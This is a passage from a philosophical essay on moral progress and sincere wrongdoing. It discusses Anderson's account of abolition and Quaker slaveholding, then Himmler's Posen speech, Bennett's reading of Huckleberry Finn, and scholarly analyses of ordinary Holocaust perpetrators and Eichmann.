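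The same paper argues that moral blindness alone cannot explain the delay, and the minutes support this. In the 1712 letter the Yearly Meeting wrote that concern about slavery had "rested on our minds for many years". Leaders who wrote this can't simply have been blind to it. Some of them probably felt what Patrick Henry felt, while others avoided a conclusion they could have reached, which is closer to affected ignorance. But a craftsman who bought his first slave in 1740 because his neighbours had them may well have been a sincere wrongdoer.

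### Elizabeth Anderson on bias and contention

Drawing on the history of American abolition, the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson (2015) is less hopeful about moral argument. She holds that white abolitionists used the standard methods of moral philosophy, but that these largely failed to persuade slavery's defenders. The defenders accepted the Golden Rule and the equality of souls before God, but disputed how these principles applied to slaves. Asking them to imagine being a slave failed for a similar reason. Someone who believed that Africans needed masters could imagine being an African and conclude that he would want a kind master.

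Reflective equilibrium, in which a person adjusts principles and judgements about particular cases until they fit together, did no better. It can expose a contradiction, but the person can resolve it by changing either the principle or the judgement. White abolitionists and slavery's defenders also shared many racist, authoritarian and biblical premises, so a defender could make his beliefs consistent and still own people.

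Anderson argues that power over others corrupts judgement. Tam's *Why Moral Reasoning is Insufficient for Moral Progress* sets out this argument in detail before criticising it. In Anderson's view, people who can enforce their wishes find it very hard to tell what they want from what is right, and they bend facts or principles without noticing. Her example is the French philosopher Condorcet, who opposed slavery and believed in universal rights, but wanted emancipation to be gradual because he imagined that freed slaves would take revenge and that the colonies would collapse. He thought the masters could meanwhile teach their slaves to use freedom responsibly, although the masters had robbed, raped and killed them.

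Since Condorcet already had the right principle, another argument for it would not have helped him. Anderson thinks such people need to meet organised resistance, which she calls contention. It includes petitions, boycotts, disobedience and revolt, and the oppressed must take part. "The powerful won't really listen to reason," she writes, until they can no longer routinely enforce their desires. Contention also supplies information. When slaves in the French Caribbean and the American South ran away, broke tools and fought back, the authorities were forced to notice what masters were doing and granted slaves a few rights, such as free Saturday afternoons and the right to make formal complaints. Later, black soldiers gave white observers evidence against the belief that black people were unfit for freedom. Black abolitionists also corrected their white allies, who tended to ask for pity and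 protection instead of equal rights.

### Emancipation as an experiment in living

Contention is mainly a way of reducing bias. *Pragmatism and Moral Progress* (Anderson, 2023) pairs it with another method, the experiment in living, in which a society tries a new rule, lives with the results, and revises the rule accordingly. Anderson judges the process of change to avoid begging the question. Calling abolition progress merely because slavery was wrong assumes the point in dispute, but if people came to oppose slavery by learning something, that is independent evidence that they improved.

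Emancipation was such an experiment on a large scale. *The Quest for Free Labor* (Anderson, 2014) examines Haiti, Jamaica and the United States, which all had to find out how plantation societies would work with free labour. Many white abolitionists judged the results by plantation standards. They saw output fall and freed people refuse long hours, and concluded that former slaves were lazy or incapable of freedom. Freed people had better explanations. They were growing food for their families instead of sugar for export, recovering from injuries, and spending time at home. They were also refusing to work under a master, as white republicans thought a free man should.

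The people affected by an experiment of this kind therefore need to help decide what counts as success. Anderson argues that freed people's disputes over hours and terms of work changed what others understood free labour to mean. This seems the strongest part of her case, because people drew opposite conclusions from the same fact, a smaller sugar crop, until somebody asked the people who grew it what they wanted. It also shows a limit of the method, since the results needed interpretation, as the Bible had, and planters had strong reasons to keep misreading them.

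### How much one history can prove

Anderson's theory is broad for the evidence behind it. The emancipations in Haiti, Jamaica and the United States belonged to one connected Atlantic history and influenced each other. The historian Christopher Leslie Brown argues, in an interview with 80,000 Hours, that no lasting and successful moral campaign against slavery existed anywhere before the British one of the eighteenth century. If he is right, nobody can check a theory of abolition against a second, independent case. This problem affects rival theories too, and should make everyone less confident about what moral progress requires. Her theory also doesn't easily explain progress for victims who can't organise. Infants and animals can't campaign for themselves, yet many countries have laws to protect them. She could reply that contention is only one way of reducing bias, though advocates who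 speak for others may misjudge their needs, as the white abolitionists did.

The Quakers fit her view poorly because argument did persuade them. Enslaved people had no say in the Yearly Meeting, and its main reason for acting in 1758 was the Golden Rule, which had supposedly settled nothing. Woolman changed individual minds by talking to people quietly.

But the same argument had failed for seventy years, and it succeeded soon after the Quaker elite lost political power. That is roughly what Anderson would predict, although the elite did not lose power to their slaves. Slave resistance had also affected the critics. Lay never forgot the suicide in Barbados, and he made his protest in a decade of slave revolts. And after 1758 the meeting backed persuasion with penalties. I think argument was necessary and worked slowly, on people who already shared a principle, belonged to a body that could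 discipline them, and could live without slaves.

Economic and political explanations compete with both views. Sottile argues that German immigration gave rich Quakers cheap alternatives to slaves, and that after 1756 the meeting was the last place where they had influence, so the threat of losing their position there mattered to them. Craftsmen had less standing in the meeting to lose, and giving up slaves would hurt their workshops more. They also had to support any freed slave who fell into need, and they gave up their slaves much more reluctantly. This helps explain who complied first, but it explains the timing of 1758 less well, because by Sottile's own account the war had made servants scarce and slave labour more attractive. Slaves also fell from 10.7 to 7.5 per cent of Philadelphia's whole population between 1770 and 1775, which suggests that something besides Quaker discipline was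 contributing to the decline by then.

Tam raises a different objection, arguing that most Britons knew slavery was wrong well before the campaign against the slave trade began in 1787. Defenders of the trade in Parliament mostly avoided questions of justice and talked about national prosperity. Tam thinks people were kept passive by a social norm, which members of a group believe they owe it to each other to follow. Campaigners broke the norm by persuading Britons that the trade disgraced the nation. Former slaves such as Olaudah Equiano were a small minority of the campaigners. Slaves had always rebelled, so Tam doubts that their resistance can explain why Parliament abolished the trade in 1807 and not earlier. Anderson's supporters can answer that revolts and the testimony of former slaves had helped to persuade the campaigners, which Tam largely grants.

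Tam's account fits the Quakers rather well. In 1711 the Yearly Meeting excused its caution by noting that Quakers elsewhere were "concerned in it as much as we are". Hendricks and his friends had appealed to the group's honour in 1688, warning that Pennsylvania was getting a bad name in Europe because its Quakers handled men like cattle. But honour can't be the whole explanation, since that appeal failed along with the rest of their protest.

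Anderson's view is most persuasive on what the Quakers left uncorrected. In *Quakers and Slavery*, Soderlund (1985) finds that the reformers succeeded only after diluting their goals, and that they left later abolitionists a gradual, paternalistic and segregationist model. Under the 1774 rules, local meetings had to press owners to release slaves who were "found suitable for liberty". Like Condorcet, the Quakers had condemned slavery but still assumed that white people should judge who was ready for freedom.

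## Heinrich Himmler and the conflict between sympathy and principle

The Quakers who gave up slaveholding accepted that the Golden Rule covered Africans as well as themselves. Heinrich Himmler, who commanded the SS and directed the murder of Europe's Jews, told senior SS officers that no such rule applied to foreigners. He spoke to ninety-two of them for about three hours on 4 October 1943 in Posen, now the Polish city of Poznań. *Partial Translation of Document 1919-PS* (1946), which American prosecutors published in Nazi Conspiracy and Aggression, quotes him as saying that an SS man must be honest, decent and loyal "to members of our own blood and to nobody else".

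Most of the speech was about the war, but for about two minutes Himmler discussed "the extermination of the Jewish race". He said most of his listeners knew what it was to see a hundred corpses lying together, or five hundred, or a thousand. They had seen it through and, with a few exceptions, had "remained decent fellows", which he called "a page of glory in our history". He said they had done it for love of their people, and that "our spirit, our soul, our character has not suffered injury from it". He also said that the SS had handed the victims' wealth to the state, and that any man who took even one mark of it for himself would die.

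The killing was largely complete by then, although the SS murdered more than 400,000 Hungarian Jews at Auschwitz the following year. The historian Richard J. Evans estimates in *Ordinary Germans and the ‘Final Solution’* that at least 5.5 million Jews, and probably about 6 million, were killed over the whole war. The philosopher Berel Lang writes in *Uncovering Certain Mischievous Questions About the Holocaust* (2002) that historians generally accept a range of 5.2 to 6 million.

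### What the secrecy implies

Himmler told the officers that they could talk frankly among themselves but would never mention the killings in public. Two days later he gave a similar speech to Nazi party leaders. According to the Beate Klarsfeld Foundation's *The Holocaust and the Neo-Nazi Mythomania* (1978), he told them that somebody might tell the German people more in the distant future, but it would be better to "carry the secret to the grave".

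Evans takes this as a sign that Himmler himself thought the extermination a crime, though a necessary one. Evans sees no other reason why the history books would never dare to mention it. This doesn't quite follow, because people who hide refugees from the police also keep quiet about it, and they do so out of fear of punishment, not because they think it wrong. Himmler doubted the public's nerve. He complained that eighty million Germans approved of the policy in general, but that each wanted to spare one "decent Jew" and none had watched the killing. He also told the officers that they had "the moral right" to do what they did.

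The secrecy shows that Himmler knew how most other people would judge him. He could not have said of murder what John Newton could say of the slave trade, that no friend had ever raised a doubt about it. In his second speech he said people had asked him about the women and children. He replied that he had no right to kill the men and then let their children grow up to take revenge. If that danger existed at all, his own killings had created it.

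### Huckleberry Finn, Himmler and Jonathan Edwards

The philosopher Jonathan Bennett (1974), in *The Conscience of Huckleberry Finn*, argued that Himmler had a morality. Bennett used "bad morality" to mean principles that a person sincerely holds and that we deeply disapprove of. He used "sympathy" for every kind of fellow-feeling, such as pity for someone in pain or reluctance to bring misfortune on others. Sympathy in this sense is a feeling, not a judgement about what one ought to do, so it can conflict with good principles as well as bad ones. For example, a mother may have to hand her sick child to a doctor even though the child screams at the sight of the doctor. Bennett then compared three people whose principles were bad.

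Huckleberry Finn, the boy who narrates Mark Twain's 1884 novel, is travelling down the Mississippi on a raft with Jim, a runaway slave. As they approach the free states, Huck's conscience starts to trouble him. He has learned in Missouri that a slave is property, so he thinks he is helping to rob Jim's owner, Miss Watson, who never did him any harm. He is horrified when Jim talks of stealing his own children out of slavery. Huck sets off in a canoe to report Jim, who calls after him that Huck is the only friend he has. When two slave hunters ask whether the man on the raft is white or black, Huck tries to tell the truth but can't. He says, "He's white," and despises himself for being weak.

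Huck does the right thing through weakness of will. Bennett pointed out that all of Huck's arguments favour turning Jim in, and that only a feeling holds him back. Afterwards Huck decides to give up on morality and "do whichever come handiest at the time". He doesn't consider keeping morality and revising his principles.

Bennett thought that Himmler's principles overrode his sympathies. He read the Posen speech as praise for men who had kept their human sympathies and killed in spite of them. Himmler spoke elsewhere of a narrow path between becoming "heartless ruffians" and suffering nervous breakdowns. When his physician, Felix Kersten, protested about the suffering of the Jews, Himmler reportedly answered that greatness had to step over dead bodies and that this would be a great burden for him. Kersten attributed Himmler's nausea and stomach cramps to a divided mind, and Bennett accepted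 this diagnosis.

The third person, the New England theologian Jonathan Edwards, seems to have felt no sympathy that conflicted with his principles. Edwards preached in the first half of the eighteenth century that God justly condemns people to eternal torment. He argued that any offence against God is infinitely bad, because God is infinitely excellent, and therefore deserves infinite punishment. He said the saints in heaven would rejoice as they watched the damned suffer, feeling "no love nor pity" for them because they would know that God had none. Bennett called this morality worse than Himmler's. But he judged Edwards's feelings only from theological writings and sermons, where Edwards may have suppressed any pity he felt, and Bennett himself hoped that these didn't show the whole truth.

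### Bennett's remedy

Bennett concluded that people should let their sympathies put pressure on their principles. His example was the English poet Wilfred Owen, who went into the First World War as an enthusiastic soldier and became what Bennett called "a virtual pacifist". One of Owen's poems describes a soldier who doesn't get his mask on in time during a gas attack. Owen wrote that anyone who had watched the man choke would stop telling children that it is sweet and fitting to die for one's country. Bennett admitted that he couldn't document Owen's change of mind in detail, but the poem shows how a feeling might make it impossible to keep holding a principle.

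Bennett didn't think sympathy should always override principle. He thought it was right to fight for the Allies in the Second World War, and that a soldier who saw ghastly things in that war should not have let them turn him into a pacifist. Principles also help people to behave well when they are tired, angry or depressed and feel little sympathy for others.

The remedy is harder to apply to oneself than to Himmler. Nobody can sensibly say "I believe this, but it is false" or "These are my moral principles, and they are bad", because believing something involves thinking it true and holding a principle involves thinking it right. But a person can accept each of their beliefs and still expect some of them to be false, as a careful author stands behind every sentence of a book and still expects it to contain mistakes. Bennett accepted every item in his own morality but was sure that it could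 improve, meaning that it could change in ways he would later be glad of.

But being glad afterwards is a weak test. An SS man who had lost his horror of shooting people might be glad of that too, and Himmler congratulated his officers on having become hard. Simon Blackburn's account of moral error faces a similar difficulty, because it relies on what a person would count as an improvement. Bennett therefore needs a reason to think sympathy improves people's principles more reliably than other experiences do.

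### Whether Himmler had any sympathy to overcome

In *Moral Blindsight and Huckleberry Finn*, Richard Holton argues that Bennett completely misread Himmler. Earlier in the same speech, Himmler had said that decency was only for Germans. He called the Slavs "human animals", promised them the decency that Germans showed to animals, and said that worrying about them was "a crime against our own blood". Holton finds no evidence that Himmler ever sympathised with his victims. In 1928, long before he murdered anyone, Himmler had also complained to his fiancée about his stomach and blamed the effort of being "good and decent" all the time.

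The speech largely supports Holton. The National WWII Museum's *The Exterminationist Mindset* notes that Himmler showed sympathy for the killers, because their task was hard, but none for the people they killed. When he mentioned Soviet prisoners who had died of hunger and exhaustion, he regretted only the loss of their labour. About three million Soviet prisoners died during the war, according to Lang. If this is how Himmler felt in general, he belongs with Edwards, and Bennett has no real example of a bad morality defeating sympathy.

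Some of the men who did the shooting may have been different from Himmler. He worried about their nerves, so the work evidently disturbed them. But someone can feel sick at the sight of corpses without pitying the dead, and can feel sorry mainly for himself for having to look at them.

Himmler also countered pity by appealing to sympathy for other people. He imagined an officer who refused to make women and children dig an anti-tank ditch because the work would kill them. He would tell this officer that without the ditch German soldiers would die, "and they are sons of German mothers". Here sympathy for German mothers was helping to support the bad morality, whereas Bennett had set sympathy and bad morality against each other. Himmler's officers would also have had to pity people they regarded as enemies or animals, while the dying man in Owen's poem was a fellow soldier, whom Owen's society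 already expected him to pity.

They also held false beliefs about Jews. Himmler told them that without the extermination, Jewish saboteurs and agitators would have brought Germany back to the crisis of 1916 and 1917. Leading Nazis believed that Jewish revolutionaries had caused Germany's defeat in the First World War, and anyone who believed this could think it cruel to Germans to spare the Jews. Hitler said much the same to senior officers in May 1944. Learning the truth about the First World War would have removed this justification, but it would not have changed Himmler's principle that the lives of Russians and Czechs mattered only for their usefulness to Germany.

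### Conviction or management

In October 1943 Himmler had good practical reasons to talk about decency. Germany had been losing ground since its defeat at Stalingrad, and Italy had surrendered in September. Evans and the article *Himmler's Posen speech* both argue that Himmler described the genocide so openly to remind his listeners that they were accomplices and had to fight to the end. About fifty officers who had missed the speech received a copy and had to acknowledge it. In March the propaganda minister, Joseph Goebbels, had written in his diary that people who have burned their bridges fight harder.

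Himmler also needed his generals to obey. Later in the speech he said that a man who couldn't answer for an order should ask to be excused from it. His superior might insist, or might decide that the man had lost his nerve and retire him on a pension. So Himmler acknowledged that an officer could object, but treated persistent objection as weakness. Calling the murders a hard duty also served to keep officers obedient, because an uneasy officer could take his unease as proof of how much he was sacrificing.

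Himmler described his own attitude differently to different audiences. *Moral Delusion* (1981), a reply to Bennett, cites passages in Kersten's memoirs in which Himmler answers pleas for the Jews by saying that Hitler would have him hanged. It also cites reports that he claimed to have protested against the order to exterminate them. He supposedly joked that "Kersten massages a life out of me with every rub", an odd remark for a man of fixed principle. But in May 1944 he told a group of generals that he had carried out the order from "a sense of obedience and absolute conviction". Neither version is very trustworthy. Kersten was asking for mercy, so Himmler had a reason to blame Hitler, and Kersten had a reason to present himself as a rescuer. When Himmler spoke to the generals, he wanted their loyalty.

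*Himmler's Posen speech* claims that the Nazis recognised no right or wrong in the struggle between peoples, only the right of the strong to kill the weak. Himmler's statement that "What is hard is good" gives this view some support. But if he had thought the strong could do as they liked, he would have had no moral reason to forbid his men to steal from the dead. The ban isn't decisive evidence, because it also protected the state's income. The best evidence that he cared about decency is his correspondence with his fiancée in 1928, when he had no killers to reassure. Only her letters survive, and they show at most that he wanted to be a decent man, not that he thought genocide was decent.

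Himmler probably believed much of what he said and also found it useful. He seems to have sincerely believed that only German lives mattered, though his readiness to blame Hitler suggests that he was less steady about the killing itself. He also praised his listeners for having remained decent, which only works on people who want to be decent, as many lower-ranking killers apparently did.

### What Huck knew

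Philosophers have also disputed Bennett's reading of Huck. *Mr Bennett on Huckleberry Finn* (1975) observes that if sympathy is a mere feeling with no reasons behind it, then its victory is a victory of irrationality over reason. It is then hard to see why anyone should revise a principle because of sympathy.

Nomy Arpaly's interpretation avoids this problem. She holds that Huck responds to a real moral reason without knowing it. On the raft he constantly takes in evidence that Jim is a person like himself, and although he never thinks it over, it keeps him from handing Jim to the slave hunters. He deserves credit for protecting Jim even though he believes it is wrong. On this view, a feeling can carry moral information that a person's stated principles leave out. *Huck Finn, Moral Reasons and Sympathy* (2012) defends the related position that many of our moral responses to other people don't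 depend on moral beliefs about them.

In *Huckleberry Finn's Conscience*, Steve Clarke (2020) says that Bennett and Arpaly both pay too little attention to the end of the novel. Slave catchers have locked Jim in a cabin, and Huck's friend Tom Sawyer insists on staging a long, romantic escape when they could easily free him at once. Over three weeks the boys fill the cabin with rats, snakes and spiders, and hide a piece of a brass candlestick in Jim's food, which badly damages his teeth. Huck goes along with this and shows no concern for Jim. Tom has known all along that Miss Watson freed Jim in her will.

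Clarke finds the same weakness in the scene that Bennett admired. When Jim talks of stealing his children, Huck sympathises with their owner, a man he has never met, and feels nothing for the children. Huck's bad morality has already shaped the sympathy that was supposed to correct it. Clarke adds that Paul Bloom, Jesse Prinz and others working in moral psychology stress how far prejudice shapes ordinary empathy. He also doubts that Huck sees Jim as a full person by the time Huck meets the slave hunters. Huck may have sensed only that Jim deserves somewhat better treatment than other slaves, which would explain his lie to them equally well.

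Holton denies that Huck is sure he is doing wrong. When Twain read the scene aloud on a lecture tour in 1895 and 1896, he added a line in which Huck can't tell "whether I was doing right or doing wrong". Twain's notes describe a collision between "a sound heart & a deformed conscience". In another tour passage, Huck complains that his conscience would have kept him awake whatever he chose. Holton concludes that Huck's sympathy already feels like a moral demand to him, and that his conscience is an unreliable monitor that applies any rule he has picked up. These additions came more than ten years after the novel, so they are better evidence of what Twain thought than of what the published Huck thinks.

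Holton compares sympathy with eyesight. We normally believe what we see, although we can disbelieve it when we know it is an optical illusion. In the same way, sympathising with someone normally makes us think that they matter. If Holton is right, sympathy is fallible evidence, and Bennett has the reason he needed for letting it challenge a principle.

A novel can't show how often this happens, but Holton also quotes one of Twain's own memories. Twain grew up in Missouri and, as a schoolboy, didn't know anything was wrong with slavery. When he was ten, he saw a man kill a slave by throwing a lump of iron ore at his head. He believed the man had a right to do it, "and yet it seemed a pitiful thing and somehow wrong", though he couldn't have explained why. Twain wrote this down in 1897, long after he had turned against slavery, so he may have embellished the memory. If it is accurate, he sensed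 through sympathy that the killing was wrong, although nobody around him had taught him so.

It did not make him question slavery at the time, and Huck never questions it either. Huck is surprised to notice that Jim misses his wife and children as much as white people miss theirs. Later Jim gives up his chance of escape so that a doctor can treat Tom's bullet wound, and Huck decides that Jim must be "white inside". He makes an exception for Jim and keeps his low opinion of other black people. The Germans whom Himmler mocked did the same when each asked to spare one decent Jew. Sympathy of this kind may save the person who arouses it without leading the sympathizer to question the principle.

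Clarke answers that people also need to deliberate consciously about their moral assumptions. Bennett partly agreed, since he blamed Huck's failure on Huck's refusal to think abstractly. Jim grieved for his family as white people did, so Huck could have asked whether other slaves did too. Owen took that step when he moved from considering one man's death to considering the principle that had sent him to war.

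## Ordinary participants in the Holocaust who thought themselves decent

Thousands of people less powerful than Himmler carried out the killing, including reserve policemen, a pharmacist and a university anatomist. In *Distortions of Normativity*, the philosophers Herlinde Pauer-Studer and David Velleman (2010) ask why morality did not make mass murder unthinkable for such people. They argue that people in Nazi Germany still believed in abstract moral principles such as duty, moderation and the defence of their community. In their view, these principles were sound, but Germans misapplied them because they had learned to interpret them in new ways and to notice some facts and overlook others.

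Pauer-Studer and Velleman adapt Barbara Herman's idea of rules of moral salience, which people learn from their society. Kant's test of an action is whether everyone could act on the principle behind it. Herman pointed out that a person must describe the action before applying the test, and must already know which of its features raise a moral question. If a policeman describes his work as securing a district and leaves out the people he is shooting, the test won't show him that he is doing wrong. Pauer-Studer and Velleman distinguish two functions of Herman's rules, directing attention and giving content to abstract ideas such as equal consideration. They doubt that all of this takes the form of rules, so they prefer to call it the social articulation of morality.

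### From self-defence to murder

Almost everyone accepts that a community may defend itself against people trying to destroy it. The Nazis kept this principle but changed the beliefs people relied on when applying it.

The Nazi government first excluded Jews from the national community. A law of April 1933 barred them from public employment, and the Nuremberg Laws of 1935 took away their citizenship, so a Jewish neighbour no longer counted as a fellow German. Propaganda then presented Jews as attackers. In March 1942 Hitler said that Jewish "wire pullers" had united democracy and Bolshevism in a conspiracy to annihilate Europe. Anyone who believed him could see the Soviet army and the British bombers as parts of one Jewish assault. Since the supposed attacker was a race, its children belonged to it as much as its soldiers did. To people who believed that either the Germans or the Jews had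 to perish, sparing anyone looked reckless. A man who believed this and felt pity would regard it as a temptation to fail his own people.

Pauer-Studer and Velleman conclude that the perpetrators' fundamental principles stayed intact. This seems too generous, because the ordinary principle of self-defence does not permit killing an attacker's baby. Even if the conspiracy had existed, someone who shot infants to defeat it would have needed a different principle, one that treated guilt or danger as inherited. They could reply that this was a new interpretation of the old principle, but if an interpretation permits what the principle was meant to forbid, it is hard to distinguish from a new principle.

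What Nazi officials were willing to consider also changed quickly. In May 1940 Himmler was planning to send the Jews to a colony in Africa or elsewhere, and he rejected physical extermination as "un-German and impossible". In July 1941 an SS official, Rolf-Heinz Höppner, warned Adolf Eichmann that there might not be enough food that winter for the Jews of the Warthe region, in annexed Poland. He suggested that using some quick-acting agent to kill those who couldn't work might be "the most humane solution". Höppner still used "humane" to mean sparing people pain, but he compared only two ways of killing them, starvation and a quick-acting agent, and did not consider feeding them.

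### Three men who kept a record

Pauer-Studer and Velleman test their thesis on three men whose letters and diaries date from the time of the killings.

Karl Kretschmer, a pharmacist, joined the Nazi Party only in 1939, and the SS turned him down after he failed a course on ideology. In 1942 he served on the Russian front with a unit that carried out mass executions. He wrote to his wife that the sight of the dead, including women and children, was "not very cheering", but that Germans were fighting for their survival and the air raids showed what the enemy had planned for them. He assured his family that their daddy was "not shooting immoderately". In a letter of 19 October he admitted to "stupid thoughts about what we are doing in this country". But he reasoned that, since he approved of the operation, the trouble was only that he was too weak to stand the sight of corpses, and that he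 could cure this by seeing more of them.

Pauer-Studer and Velleman see a resemblance between Kretschmer's thinking and Aristotle's teaching that people acquire virtue by habit and that it lies between two extremes. Kretschmer sought a middle course between refusing to shoot and enjoying it, which let him murder people and still think himself moderate. The letters also suggest a less innocent state of mind. He told his wife that the posting let him support the family very well, and that he did not want to think or write about the matter any further. He had doubts and used the ideology to suppress them, which comes close to wilful ignorance.

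The second man, Felix Landau, was an Austrian who had joined a Nazi youth organisation at fifteen and taken part in the attempted coup of 1934, in which the chancellor was killed. In the summer of 1941 he volunteered for a killing unit near Lvov, partly because of an unhappy love affair. He wrote on 3 July that he had little inclination to shoot defenceless people, "even if they are only Jews", and would prefer honest combat. Two days later he described the shooting of thirty-two Poles. One of them, already under a layer of sand, put up a hand and pointed to his heart. Landau wrote, "What is a human being?" The following week he wondered what his victims were thinking as they dug their graves. He remembered facing a machine gun himself in 1934, and thought it strange that he felt no pity.

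Landau could therefore imagine himself in the victims' place, but this did not change what he did. Most of the diary is about his mistress and his work. He described shooting people, rearranging their bodies with a pickaxe, tidying the building and drawing up plans as successive tasks in a long day, and wrote, "Everyone admired my work." After he had twenty Jewish workers shot for refusing to work, he noted that everything was running smoothly. Pauer-Studer and Velleman think he judged himself as a good workman and had barely absorbed Nazi ideology. The first claim is persuasive, but the second is hard to accept because he had been in the movement since boyhood. He also reprimanded a colleague for stroking a Jewish woman's chin. He wanted an army major locked up for saying that the army protected Jews, so he had heard at least one German officer object.

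Johann Paul Kremer was less sympathetic to the ideology and much better educated. He was fifty-eight, taught anatomy at the University of Münster, and had a doctorate in philosophy. He arrived at Auschwitz on 30 August 1942 to replace a sick surgeon, and three days later he attended his first "special action", the SS term for a gassing. His job was to wait near the gas chamber in case the fumes overcame any of the SS men. He wrote in his diary that Dante's *Inferno* seemed almost a comedy by comparison. On 5 September he called another gassing "the most horrible of all horrors", and noted that men competed for the duty because it brought extra vodka, cigarettes, sausage and bread. He numbered the special actions he attended. There were fourteen in three months, and the SS killed more than 10,000 people at them.

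Kremer was also studying the effects of starvation. He picked out emaciated prisoners whom another doctor had marked for death, and questioned them about their weight loss as they lay on the dissecting table. An orderly then killed them by injection, and Kremer took samples of liver, spleen and pancreas. After the war he pointed out that he had never given a lethal injection himself.

He was capable of indignation. In January 1943 he learned that he had lost a professorship because his paper on heredity contradicted Nazi racial doctrine. He wrote that there was no Aryan or Jewish science, "only true or false science", compared himself to Galileo, and said he could almost feel ashamed to be a German. Since he was willing to write this down, fear of discovery can't explain why he never called the gassings a crime.

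Pauer-Studer and Velleman think he saw his role as medical. They rely partly on the psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton's interviews with former SS doctors. When doctors new to Auschwitz protested that choosing people for the gas chambers was no job for a doctor, older colleagues compared it to battlefield triage. Some doctors argued for gassing more of the arriving prisoners to prevent epidemics. They called the gassings "Therapia Magna", at first as a joke and later in earnest.

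This describes Kremer's collecting of specimens well. It is partly a guess when applied to the gassings, because his first diary entries about them express horror rather than professional calm. He noticed that something terrible was happening, but seems not to have asked whether he should take part.

The case of another Auschwitz doctor is better evidence for the thesis. Konrad Morgen, an SS judge who investigated the camp about a year later, testified in August 1946 that the head of the camp's Gestapo had suggested that this doctor kill pregnant Polish women, and that the doctor refused because it was against his professional ethics (Nuremberg Trials Project, *Transcript for IMT*). Yet by Kremer's account all the SS doctors took turns at the gassings. If both accounts are true, medical ethics still influenced some of what doctors did at Auschwitz, but they did not apply it to the killings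 that the camp existed to carry out.

Herman thinks these men were in a better position to see the truth than Pauer-Studer and Velleman allow. She told Pauer-Studer and Velleman that German culture was rich enough to challenge what the Nazis taught, which makes the perpetrators responsible for their false beliefs. They answer that the regime had left no room for people to work out a better understanding together. They add that many people who rescued Jews could not name any principle behind what they had done. A typical explanation was "But that's only normal." These rescuers apparently needed no argument beyond seeing someone in danger.

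### Józefów, July 1942

The best-known group of ordinary men who killed in the Holocaust, Reserve Police Battalion 101, consisted largely of middle-aged family men from working-class and lower-middle-class Hamburg. In *One Day in Jozefow*, Browning (1991) explains how they came to be killing Jews. The German authorities in Poland had orders to clear the ghettos but almost no troops for the task, so they put together makeshift forces from whatever units they could find.

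Early on 13 July 1942, about five hundred men of the battalion gathered outside Józefów, a Polish town with around 1,800 Jewish inhabitants. LitCharts' *Ordinary Men*, a study guide to Browning's 1992 book of that name, recounts how their commander, Major Wilhelm Trapp, spoke to them with tears in his eyes. He called the task "frightfully unpleasant", said the order came from the highest authorities, and reminded them that enemy bombs were killing German women and children. Then he told them that any of the older men who did not feel up to it could step out.

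One man, Otto-Julius Schimke, stepped forward. According to a passage from Browning's *Ordinary Men* quoted by LitCharts, his captain began to berate him, but Trapp protected Schimke, and ten or twelve others then stepped forward too. They handed in their rifles and waited for other duties. The rest of the battalion rounded up the Jews, set aside the men who could work, and shot about 1,500 people in the woods. Some policemen asked to stop once they had begun. The book estimates that perhaps 10 per cent of the battalion, and certainly no more than 20 per cent, did not become killers.

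Because of Trapp's offer, the others could not claim that they had been forced to shoot. Browning explains their participation mainly by careerism and pressure from comrades. The men had little time to think, and anyone who stepped out left the others to do the dirty work. Some later said they had been afraid of looking like cowards, while one admitted that he had been a coward to shoot. Those who refused usually said they were too weak to kill, and rarely that they were too good. This supports Pauer-Studer and Velleman, since even men who did the right thing described it as a failing, much as Kretschmer described his doubts. One policeman shot only children and infants, and told himself he was releasing them from their misery.

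The political scientist Daniel Goldhagen used many of the same court records for *Hitler's Willing Executioners* (1996) and reached a different conclusion. He argued that German culture had long contained an "eliminationist" antisemitism, and that the policemen killed Jews because they thought it right. If they could refuse with little punishment and did not, he reasoned, the simplest explanation is that they agreed with the order. Goldhagen also stressed their gratuitous cruelty, which is hard to explain by peer pressure. He and Browning debated the question at the United States Holocaust Memorial Museum in April 1996, and the museum published their contributions as *The “Willing Executioners”/“Ordinary Men” Debate*. Browning agreed that antisemitism mattered but denied that it was enough to explain the killing. He has pointed out that the battalion also killed Poles, and that it included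 fourteen men from Luxembourg who had not grown up in this German culture but seem to have behaved much like the rest.

The records can't settle this, because most of the testimony comes from criminal investigations in the 1960s. Admitting to hatred of Jews would have strengthened the case against a policeman, so the men's silence about antisemitism is weak evidence for Browning's view. Goldhagen therefore discounted testimony in which the men excused themselves, but this removed much of the evidence that could have counted against his own view. Browning's mixture of motives fits the first day better, at least, because men who killed out of conviction would have had less reason to ask to stop. If he is right, many of the men were not fully sincere wrongdoers, because they had some idea that the killing was wrong but were less troubled by it than by the thought of letting their comrades down.

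### Adolf Eichmann and the "inability to think"

Eichmann organised the deportations from an office, so he was not under pressure from comrades in a firing squad. The political philosopher Hannah Arendt reported on his trial in *Eichmann in Jerusalem* (1963), whose subtitle made the phrase "the banality of evil" famous. She meant that the man was banal, not the evil. She attributed his crimes to "an inability to think", and in particular to think from anyone else's standpoint. Her best example came from his police interrogation, where he repeatedly explained to Captain Less, a German Jew, why he had never risen above lieutenant colonel, and plainly expected sympathy. Eichmann also said he would like to make peace with his "former enemies", as if the Jews had been the other side in a war.

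Adolf Eichmann told the police that he had long followed Kant's moral philosophy, and at his trial he gave a fairly accurate version of the categorical imperative. He had refused to make exceptions for Jews with influential friends. The judges found this especially damning, but Hannah Arendt thought it justified him in his own eyes, because to him it proved that he had acted from duty against his inclinations. She concluded that he had committed his crimes in circumstances that made it "well-nigh impossible" for him to know he was doing wrong.

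Later historians have found much more conviction in Eichmann than Arendt did. David Cesarani's biography *Becoming Eichmann* (2004), which Pauer-Studer and Velleman cite on this point, rejects the view that he was a colourless bureaucrat and emphasises his commitment to Nazi ideology. Eichmann ran the programme that forced Jews out of Vienna in 1938, and he boasted of driving 100,000 from Austria by the following May. In *Eichmann Before Jerusalem* (2011), the philosopher Bettina Stangneth studied the papers he left in Argentina, including transcripts of his conversations with the journalist Willem Sassen. She found that he had thought a good deal about what he had done and defended it. In these papers he put the survival of his own people above any universal morality, so his devotion to Kant looks like something he produced for his captors. Arendt knew only fragments of this material, and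 she had left Jerusalem before the prosecution cross-examined him.

This evidence shows that Eichmann understood what he was doing and approved of it, even if he exaggerated his zeal when he talked to Sassen. But Arendt's remark about his interrogation still holds, because a man can think hard about his own side's struggle and still have no idea how he sounds to a Jewish policeman. His ideology may even have caused this failing by teaching him that the Jewish point of view was only the enemy's.

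### Konrad Morgen, a judge in the SS

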